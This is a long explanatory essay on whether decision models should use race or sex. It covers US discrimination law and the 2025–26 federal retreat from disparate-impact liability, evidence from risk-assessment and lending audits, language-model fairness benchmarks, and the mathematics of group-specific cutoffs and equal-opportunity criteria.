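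A rule based on accurate statistics can fail even the lower standard. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It defended the rule with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18% of women. With a ratio of eleven to one, a statistician would want to include sex in a predictive model. But the Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), because being male was a very poor guide to whether a particular young man would drink and drive.

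The Constitution allows neutral rules with unequal results much more readily than Title VII does. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a police entrance test was not unconstitutional just because Black applicants failed it more often. Constitutional law is therefore closer to treatment parity, since it restricts the use of race and sex but mostly permits unequal results.

In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's 20-point bonus for minority applicants because it was fixed and took no account of the individual. The Court still allowed universities to consider race as one factor in a review of the whole application. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) largely ended that. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the goals of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were too vague for judges to measure, that categories such as "Asian" and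 "Hispanic" were crude, that favouring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited, and that the programmes had no end date.

A public agency that added race to a risk model could answer the complaint about vague goals, because it can measure how much race improves the predictions. It would still have to persuade the Court that better prediction is a compelling interest. Outside higher education, Roberts found only two interests that the Court's precedents had accepted as justifying the use of race: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent violence in prisons. The ruling also applies to private organizations that take federal money, including most hospitals, because Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars them from using any racial classification that the Constitution bars a state from using.

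### Reacting to a gap

A more cautious employer might leave race out of its model and change its approach only if the results turned out badly skewed. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests that this can be unlawful too. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rate was 58% for white candidates, 32% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for any of the lieutenant or captain posts then vacant. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters then sued.

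The firefighters won Ricci v. DeStefano by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had acted because of race, even though it discarded every candidate's results. Title VII allowed the city to do this only if it had "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A large racial gap in pass rates was not enough. The city also needed evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

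On the broadest reading of *Ricci*, a company that scraps a finished model because too few Black applicants passed has discriminated against the applicants who passed. Scholars who think some group-conscious algorithms are lawful read the case more narrowly.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII sets the same standard of proof for plaintiffs from majority and minority groups, because it protects every "individual" equally. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that she had lost a promotion to a lesbian and then her own post to a gay man. Some appeals courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce additional evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. After *Ames*, a man who brings a disparate treatment claim because he lost out at work to a model that favours women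 has to prove no more than a woman in the reverse position, even though this symmetry was hard to justify on moral grounds.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For about fifty years federal agencies held employers and lenders liable for disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact liability.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department removed this liability from its Title VI rules that December. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, and that summer the Education Department and the Federal Trade Commission abandoned their regulations or stopped bringing disparate-impact cases.

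The biggest change for lenders is the CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact in lending since 1977, under the name "effects test". The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes and has no phrase like Title VII's "otherwise adversely affect", which refers to consequences.

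Critics reasonably reply that a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending also lacks such a phrase, yet the Supreme Court read it in 2015 as covering effects. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, that this exemption would be pointless unless effects counted, and that the credit law has no equivalent. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts were free to look at "the effects of a creditor's practices", but the CFPB holds that a committee report cannot add to the statute.

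Lenders remain liable for proxies. A neutral criterion still breaks the rule if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected attribute. Because the rule covers advantaging too, a lender that started counting rent payments mainly because this raised approval rates for Black applicants might be using a proxy unlawfully. This is a worry for lenders that search for less discriminatory algorithms.

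The rule also narrows the one exception in credit law that openly allowed lenders to favour groups. The Act permits special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise have trouble getting them, and a bank could once reserve such a programme for Black or female borrowers. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They may still use a characteristic such as religion or age, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, predicts that these conditions will in practice end such programmes at for-profit lenders. The requirements for programmes run by non-profit organisations have not changed. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access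 Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB has since withdrawn its 2020 guidance on setting up such programmes.

Employment law followed in June. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, and on 4 June it formally prioritized intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Five days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests are unconstitutional.

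The opinion keeps disparate impact in employment, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, but turns the doctrine into a way of detecting hidden intent. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a particular practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work just as well for the employer with less impact. The guidelines are far more demanding of employers. They list 34 essential items of documentation for one common kind of study showing that a test predicts performance.

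### Does liability for outcomes make firms decide by race?

All these changes rely partly on the argument that if a company can lose a lawsuit because its results differ by race, it will watch those results and adjust its decisions until it seems unlikely to lose. The government would then be pushing private firms into discrimination that it could not legally carry out itself. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the best-known version of this argument in *Ricci*, writing that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". The Office of Legal Counsel also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

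New Haven acted under this pressure when it discarded a test for fear of a lawsuit that, in the Court's view, it had no strong reason to expect to lose. Lenders also compare their approval rates by race and sometimes change a policy as a result.

It is much less clear how common this is and how far it goes. Opponents of the credit rule told the CFPB that it had given no example of a lender considering race to avoid liability. Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, similarly said that the employment opinion identifies no evidence for its central claim. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports this and their other objections. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and *Callais* concerned the deliberate drawing of electoral districts by race.

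A company worried about an impact claim also has lawful ways to respond. It can show that its test predicts performance, or find a test that predicts as well and leaves a smaller gap. Neither requires it to treat two applicants differently because of race, so treatment parity can hold. This is discrimination only if choosing a rule for everyone while considering its racial results is itself a racial decision. The Office of Legal Counsel takes that view, and considers even a neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

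That is hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion. Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact, and the opinion keeps that requirement. But an employer that switches to the alternative because it has less disparate impact seems to be doing what the opinion condemns. The opinion would be easier to accept if it explained how an employer can lawfully adopt such an alternative.

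### What the retreat leaves in place

An opinion from the Justice Department binds neither Congress nor the courts. The text of Title VII has not changed. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and state and local agencies can bring them under their own laws. On 30 June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, but the Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allowed some such plans still stand. The Office of Legal Counsel doubts that those decisions can survive the Court's recent rulings on race.

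State law matters even more for lenders. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and in May 2026 Maryland added a ban on housing policies with discriminatory effects to its law. The Fair Housing Act still allows impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision rests on the statute, not the regulation that the housing department proposed to repeal. If the CFPB is right about the credit law, a bank can face a federal impact claim over its mortgages but not over its car loans.

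Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB failed to answer serious objections, most of which were raised in the roughly 64,500 comments it received. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling in either case. The judges do not have to defer to the CFPB's reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that courts must reach their own view of what a statute means.

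If the plaintiffs win, the effects test will return to Regulation B, and banks will again be able to reserve some loan programmes for groups that have trouble getting credit. They still will not be able to use race or sex in an ordinary scoring model, because that ban is much older than the 2026 rule and neither lawsuit challenges it.

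## The case for using the attribute to predict accurately

Many economists and statisticians object to banning the use of protected attributes because a model that ignores a predictive attribute makes avoidable mistakes. For example, a short credit history can mean different things for women and men. A model that ignores sex then gives both the same estimate, which is wrong for both.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men with identical criminal records are awaiting trial. If the court released all of them, 20 of the women and 40 of the men would reoffend. The court detains anyone whose estimated risk is 25% or more. A model that ignores sex puts everyone's risk at 30%, because 60 of the 200 would reoffend, and the court detains all 200. A model that uses sex puts the women at 20% and the men at 40%, so the court releases the women and detains the men.

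A cutoff of 25% implies that preventing one crime is worth detaining four people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets such cutoffs by the same arithmetic as the lender's 80%. Detention is worthwhile only when a person's risk exceeds the harm of detaining someone divided by the value of preventing a crime. The blind policy prevents 60 crimes, worth 240 detentions, and detains 200 people, for a net gain of 40. The policy that uses sex prevents 40 crimes, worth 160 detentions, and detains 100 people, for a net gain of 60. It allows 20 crimes that the blind policy would have prevented, but a court that thinks those crimes outweigh the detention of 100 women can lower its cutoff to 20% for everyone instead of hiding sex from the model.

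Adding sex to the model does not always make decisions more lenient. With a cutoff of 35%, the court would release everyone under the blind model but would jail 100 men if the model included sex. With a cutoff of 15% or 45%, adding sex would not change any decisions.

The blind estimate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size, so the smaller group usually gets the larger error. If 10 women and 90 men shared the record and reoffended at the same rates as before, the blind estimate would be 38%, which is 18 points too high for the women and 2 points too low for the men. This matters in criminal justice because researchers developed the early risk tools largely on men and tested them on women much later, according to *On behalf of women offenders* (2012). Those later tests mostly found the tools valid for women too, but a tool can rank women correctly and still overstate every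 woman's risk.

### Why the extra information should help

Anyone who is allowed to use an attribute can also choose to ignore it. The rules that may use *z* therefore include all the rules that may not, and the best rule in the larger set cannot be worse on average:

max E[value of *d*(*x*, *z*)] ≥ max E[value of *d*(*x*)].

The improvement is greater than zero only if, for some record, the groups' true risks fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the model is flexible enough to treat each group's cases separately, the inequality also holds within each group, because a rule that only has to fit women can fit them at least as well as one that also has to fit men. "Value" means whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximise, such as accuracy or profit. If the court detains a man because the model now puts his risk at 40%, he is worse off, however accurate the estimate is.

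The inequality compares the best possible rules, but a real institution has to learn its rule from past cases. To come close to the best rule, it needs enough cases from each group and a model that can represent differences between groups. The recorded outcome must also be the one the institution cares about, and future cases must resemble past ones. When these conditions fail, adding the attribute can do harm.

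Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and then applying the same cutoff to everyone. They argue that a court that ignores sex is discriminating, because it detains lower-risk women while releasing higher-risk men. Their argument draws on the economist Gary Becker's idea of taste-based discrimination, which covers decision-makers who give up something of value to avoid dealing with a group, even out of ignorance. They also point out that people who want models to ignore race and sex often want the training data to represent every group. These two positions are in tension, because if a given record implied the same risk in every group, a large enough sample of white men would be enough to train the model.

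### Sex and reoffending

Courts in Broward County, Florida, have used a commercial tool called COMPAS, which rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without taking sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and there was a similar two-point difference across the whole scale.

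A larger study found the same problem in the federal system, where probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide which offenders need intensive services. This tool also leaves out sex. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp compared the scores of 14,310 offenders with their later arrests, and Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* quotes their results. The researchers had expected little bias by sex, but at any given score men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested again, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Among offenders rated a "moderate" risk, 37% of the women and 52% of the men reoffended.

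For race, by contrast, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for Black and white offenders in a sample of more than 34,000 federal offenders. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports a similar result for COMPAS in Broward County. On these figures, the accuracy argument supports adding sex to the two tools but gives little reason to add race.

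Even for sex, the size of the error depends on the tool. Public Health Post's *Gendering Parole* describes a questionnaire for people leaving prison on parole. Women reoffended much less often than men overall, but women and men it rated "high risk" later committed violent and serious property crimes at similar rates. Skeem and colleagues warned that few researchers had tested risk tools for this kind of bias, so their result might not hold for state offenders or other tools. Wisconsin already uses sex-specific risk tools, which its Supreme Court accepted in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

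### An audit of an online lender

The clearest recent evidence on race comes from lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) draws on records from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or sex. The main data cover 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, including each borrower's monthly repayments and every feature in the platform's risk model.

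One study tested whether a lending platform earned the same return on each group. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to women and men should be about equally profitable. Default rates are a less reliable test, because they can differ even when a lender predicts perfectly. For example, if a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, most accepted borrowers might have a risk of 2% in one group and 8% in another.

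Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men paid too little interest and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was the platform's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so the policy should have made their loans more profitable. The other was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at turning down bad offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

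The platform would not share its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same features. It clearly underestimated the risk that Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. A second model that also used race and sex was well calibrated for every group. Switching to it would lower the approval rate by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise it by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. Most people surveyed by Nyarko and colleagues seemed to assume that a model using race would be harsher on Black defendants, and a similar assumption would have been correct for Black borrowers at this lender.

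Adding race and sex barely helped the model distinguish borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Given one of each, the model without them rated the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, and the model with them did so 66.7% of the time. This overall measure does not show whether estimates for a whole group are too high or too low, so a lender that looked only at it would conclude that the attributes were useless.

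The audit has some weaknesses. The platform had to guess borrowers' race and sex from their names and addresses, because the law prevents most lenders from asking. Such guesses can hide part of a racial gap. The researchers' model is only a reconstruction of the platform's, but among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men, so the platform's own model probably made similar errors. The audit covers one lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other research finding that ordinary credit scores also understate the risk of Black borrowers.

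Federal credit law bars the platform from correcting its estimates by adding race and sex. Coots and colleagues, writing before the CFPB dropped the effects test, thought the existing price gaps might also be unlawful as disparate impact.

### When adding the attribute makes predictions worse

Lenders and hospitals usually add an attribute by giving the model one extra term for it. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a model predicts an illness from age and sex. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have the illness, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. Without age and sex, the best the model can do is predict that nobody is ill, which makes 50 errors. Adding a term for being young and a term for being female reduces the errors to 24, but those errors are the 24 young women, all of whom the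 model classified correctly without the terms. The new model adds points for being young and for being female, so young women get both, even though everyone who is ill has only one of the two traits.

In data from real patients, adding group attributes to a model can lower its overall error rate but raise it for some groups. Adding age group and sex to a model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, lowered its error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In four of six medical datasets, adding group attributes in this way significantly increased errors for at least one group.

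Training a separate model for each group solves the problem of the young women, because a model that learns only from young women has no group terms to add up wrongly. But each model then has fewer cases to learn from. In a dataset of 25,366 hospital patients, separate models reduced the overall error rate on new patients by 3.2 percentage points, and the error rate of the worst-affected of six groups rose by only 0.6 points. In a dataset of 181 heart patients, they reduced the overall rate by 2.6 points, but the worst-affected group's rate rose by 8.4 points. Even a large dataset can contain a small group, and among 7,797 intensive-care patients, separate models made considerably worse predictions for HIV-positive patients over 30.

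Suriyakumar and colleagues also work out how many cases are enough. Suppose that a model using the attribute reduces a group's error rate in the training data by *ε*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the group will also benefit on new cases if its size *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ [4*D* log(2*n*/*D* + 1) + log(8/*δ*)] / *ε*²,

where *D* measures how flexible the model is. Because *ε* is squared, an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many people to confirm. The formula is cautious, and smaller groups often benefit in practice, but it explains why the promise of better predictions is least secure for small minorities.

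The researchers propose two conditions from earlier work by Ustun and colleagues. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a blind model, which doesn't use the attribute, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to belong to another group. If either condition fails, members of that group would get more accurate predictions by withholding the attribute or lying about it. A developer can check both conditions by training one extra model, the blind one. If a group fails either condition, the developer can use the blind model for that group or try a separate one. In a dataset of 2,066 patients with kidney injury, adding race and sex to the usual model raised the error rate for Black men by 2.7 points, while a separate model for Black men would have been 15.6 points better than the blind one.

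These results show that improving overall accuracy is not a good enough reason to ask people for their race or sex. Model builders commonly assume that it is, and the results weaken that assumption more than they weaken the case for using the attribute.

### Biased outcomes

The most serious objection is that a court's records contain arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men in the earlier example would reoffend, but the police would arrest only 20 of those women and 40 of those men. The model that uses sex still estimates a risk of 20% for the women and 40% for the men, so the court releases the women and holds the men because of a difference that the police created. The blind model also underestimates the risk, at 30% for everyone instead of 50%, but it at least treats the two groups alike.

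This worry is real for race. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes, and that the problem has no easy solution. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise argue that worries about unfair algorithms are in large part about how discrimination shows up in data.

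One reply is to predict arrests for violence, which researchers generally think are less distorted by uneven police recording than arrests for minor crimes. The federal study gives some support to using sex on this basis. If the police were simply overlooking women's minor offences, the gap between men and women should shrink for violent crime, but it grew from 1.53 to 2.27.

Using the attribute can help correct for biased features, but it can also compound bias in the outcome data. A model given a man's race can learn to discount arrests that reflect biased policing, which was the case for using race in Nyarko and colleagues' survey, but only if the outcome it is trained to predict is reliable. If the same officers also produce the outcome data, the model will learn that Black men with three arrests are often arrested again, and race may push their scores up. This is a strong reason to keep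 race out of a model that predicts arrests for drug possession. It applies less to the lending audit, because a missed payment means the same thing for every borrower, although a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A deeper version of the objection accepts that the prediction is correct. Black borrowers may default more often because past discrimination left their families with less money to help in an emergency, and on this view a lender that charges them more for it adds to the injustice. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, answer that fairness should change how an institution uses its predictions, for instance through group-specific thresholds, but not the predictions themselves. They tested this on college admissions and found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

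Suppose test scores predict college grades well for white applicants but poorly for Black applicants, whose schools did less to prepare them for the test. Suppose also that school grades predict well for both groups. A model that is blind to race and trained mostly on white applicants relies heavily on the test, so it often ranks weaker Black applicants above stronger ones. A model that uses race can rank Black applicants mainly by their school grades. A college that wants to admit 100 Black students can then choose a stronger 100, or admit more than 100 without lowering their average grades. This can hold even if the blind model's predictions for Black students are too high overall, as the later SAT studies found.

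This answer works only if the institution takes the second step. A college that wants more Black students may take it if the law allows. A lender has no commercial reason to take it, and US credit law would forbid it from setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants. If the lender in the audit could add race to its model but do nothing else, Black applicants would get fewer and more expensive loans. Someone who cares mainly about their access to credit therefore has a good reason to prefer the blind model. But blindness is an unreliable way to help disadvantaged groups, since the same model that undercharged Black borrowers overcharged women.

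### Language models

A similar question arises with chatbots, although a large language model has no column for sex that an engineer could delete. It learns about groups from its training text, so developers have instead tried to train models to give the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

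Treating groups alike sometimes produces false answers. Only men have historically been subject to the military draft in the United States, and a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, although a shop may not. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, in eight sets, to test whether models distinguish between groups only when the difference matters. The right answer is to distinguish between two groups in half of the questions and to treat them alike in the other half. The first score is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly. The second covers the questions where the model either picked the expected group or distinguished between groups when it should not have, and is the share of these it answered correctly. Random guessing would score about a third on each.

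In late 2024 they tested ten models. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising real differences. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising those differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would change its answer to neither sex.

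Newer models have similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on four of the eight sets. On questions about whether to increase a group's share of an occupation, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the expected answer in 77% of the cases where the benchmark calls for favouring one group. This fell to 5% when the researchers told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes, but it also fell to 6% when they only repeated the question, so the instruction itself may not have caused the drop.

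Zhang and colleagues got better scores by having the models first classify whether group membership mattered and then answer. GPT-5.6-Luna's score rose from 77% to 90%. However, it classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the occupation questions, compared with 50% in the benchmark, and in only 11% of the questions about cultural appropriation. The extra step changed how often the model distinguished between groups, but the model still did not reliably identify when to do so.

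Only some of this evidence bears on accuracy. Four of the original eight sets concern facts, such as the law or the make-up of an occupation, and a model that ignores group differences in those sets is wrong. The other four, which Zhang and colleagues used, depend on values, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may disagree with their answers. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts, and the benchmark counts only "Black Americans" as correct. Someone who believed in anti-classification would answer "neither" to every question of that kind and score zero.

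## The case for using the attribute to narrow gaps between groups

Better estimates do not always help a disadvantaged group. At the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited, they would have lowered approvals for Black applicants. People who want to narrow gaps between groups therefore use the attribute instead to set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group.

Most proponents reason from anti-subordination. Because disadvantages accumulate, an institution that selects purely by predicted success will keep selecting few people from a group that past refusals have held back. A lower cutoff for that group gives more of its members a chance now, with some loss of accuracy, and several researchers have worked out how to keep that loss as small as possible.

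### The best rule when selection rates must be equal

Suppose that selecting someone is worth 1 − *c* if she succeeds and −*c* if she doesn't. If her chance of success is *p*, selecting her is worth *p* − *c* on average. A decision rule *d* equals 1 for the people it selects and 0 for everyone else, so its value is E[*d*(*p* − *c*)]. For the lender that needed an 80% chance of repayment, *c* is 0.8, and for anyone who only wants correct predictions, it is 0.5.

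Without further conditions, the best rule selects everyone whose *p* exceeds *c*, regardless of group. Suppose this selects a larger share of group *a* than of group *b*, and the institution wants the shares to be equal. Let π_a and π_b be the two groups' shares of all applicants, and let E_a and E_b be averages within each group. The standard method attaches a price λ to the gap in selection rates and maximises

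π_a E_a[*d*(*p* − *c*)] + π_b E_b[*d*(*p* − *c*)] − λ(E_a[*d*] − E_b[*d*]).

Collecting the terms for each group turns this into

π_a E_a[*d*(*p* − *c* − λ/π_a)] + π_b E_b[*d*(*p* − *c* + λ/π_b)].

The best rule selects everyone who adds a positive amount to this total:

- in group *a*, people with *p* > *c* + λ/π_a
- in group *b*, people with *p* > *c* − λ/π_b

To find λ, the institution raises it from zero until the two selection rates match.

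In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that the best rule under exact parity uses a separate constant cutoff for each group. Parity means selecting the same share of each group, and the best way to select any given share of a group is to take the members with the highest *p*. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) found that separate constant cutoffs also give the best compromise when an institution wants to reduce the gap without closing it. Lipton and colleagues extended the proof to rules that cap the difference between selection rates or set a minimum ratio, such as 80%. They also showed that training-only methods cannot do better than separate cutoffs.

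The formula divides λ by the group's share, so the smaller group's cutoff moves further. With 900 applicants in *a* and 100 in *b*, changing the selection rate by one percentage point means changing nine decisions in *a* but only one in *b*. Moving *b*'s cutoff further therefore narrows the gap with fewer changed decisions. If *c* is 0.5 and λ is 0.018, the cutoffs are 52% for *a* and 32% for *b*. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives an explicit formula that links these shifts to the size of the gap the institution will tolerate.

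### A worked example

Two hundred people apply for a training course, half from group A and half from group B. The organizers want to accept the people who will finish it.

| Predicted chance of finishing | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 30 |
| 45% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 40 |

With the cutoff at 50%, the course accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B. A decision is correct if the course accepts someone who would finish or refuses someone who would not. On average it makes 74.5 correct decisions in A and 72.5 in B, so its overall accuracy is 73.5%.

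Lowering B's cutoff to 45%, and accepting people exactly at the cutoff, brings in 30 more people from B and equalises the selection rates at 60%. On average, 13.5 of them finish and 16.5 do not, so accepting them produces three fewer correct decisions than refusing them, and accuracy falls to 72%. The general formula gives the same result. Each group makes up half the applicants, so a λ of 0.025 puts the cutoffs at 55% for A and 45% for B. Nobody in A has a chance between 50% and 55%, so A's higher cutoff does not change any decisions.

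If the course only had to meet the 80% ratio, it would need 48 people from B. It could draw lots for 18 places among the 30 people at 45%, which would give an accuracy of 72.6%. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule may need a lottery like this when several people fall exactly on the cutoff.

The loss is small here partly because the course can grow from 90 places to 120. With only 90 places, equal rates would mean accepting 45 people from each group. This would replace 15 people in group A who have an 80% chance of finishing with 15 people in group B who have a 45% chance. The expected number of finishers would drop from 72 to about 67, and accuracy would drop to about 68%.

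### Equalising error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that equal selection rates are the wrong goal. If a larger share of group A than of group B would succeed, requiring equal rates rules out even a perfect predictor. It also lets an institution choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the rates match.

They propose comparing people who would succeed. Under what they call equal opportunity, these people have the same chance of selection in every group:

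P(*d* = 1 | *y* = 1, *z* = *a*) = P(*d* = 1 | *y* = 1, *z* = *b*).

A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal chances of selection for the people who would fail.

Their method, a form of post-processing, leaves the existing model alone and adjusts the decisions based on its scores. For each group and each possible cutoff, an analyst uses past cases to estimate the shares of eventual successes and eventual failures that the cutoff would select. To achieve equal opportunity, the analyst considers pairs of cutoffs that select the same share of successes in each group and chooses the pair with the lowest expected loss from wrong decisions. Equalized odds requires both shares to match, which a single cutoff per group usually cannot achieve. The institution may then need two cutoffs for a group, accepting everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and drawing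 lots for those in between.

On the training course, about 61.5 people in A and 45.5 in B would finish. A single cutoff at a 50% chance of finishing accepts 78% of A's finishers but only 53% of B's. If the course also accepts about 26 of the 30 people in B who have a 45% chance, it accepts 78% of finishers in both groups, and overall accuracy is 72.2%. This still fails equalized odds, because the course would accept about 31% of the people in A who drop out and 37% of those in B. Equal selection rates require accepting all 30, which raises the share of B's finishers accepted to 82%, above A's 78%.

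Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding a serious default. The most profitable policy used a different cutoff for each racial group, because the same score meant different risks in different groups. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of that policy's profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%.

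Supporters of equal opportunity accept its cost partly because the lender bears it. When a score predicts repayment poorly for a small group, a lender with a single cutoff turns away many of that group's good borrowers and has little reason to improve the score. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to accept more of the group and bear the extra defaults, so it gains from collecting better data. But borrowers can be worse off too. In the credit data, equalized odds made lending more cautious, and good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

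Equal opportunity is also hard to check, because lenders and employers never learn how the people they refused would have performed. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes this problem in both lending and hiring. The credit data avoided it only because they recorded defaults on any of a person's accounts.

In criminal justice, narrowing gaps between groups can harm the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using a risk model that excluded race and comparing rules that each detained 30% of defendants. With a single cutoff, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalising these rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and the single cutoff would have released 17% of the people detained. Equalising detention rates only among people who would not commit a violent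 crime would raise violent crime by an estimated 7%. These estimates rely on arrests for violence, so uneven policing could distort them.

### Equal prospects, unequal decisions

When the training course equalises its selection rates, it rejects ten people in A who have a 45% chance of finishing and accepts 30 people in B who have the same chance. Any of the ten could complain that she was rejected only because she is not in B. If the course were limited to 90 places, her complaint would be even stronger, because the course would reject people in A who are much more likely to finish than some of the people it accepts from B.

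Even people who reject anti-classification can raise this objection. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for example, would let models use sex but still want a single cutoff for everyone. US law already requires a single cutoff in employment tests, at least for race and sex.

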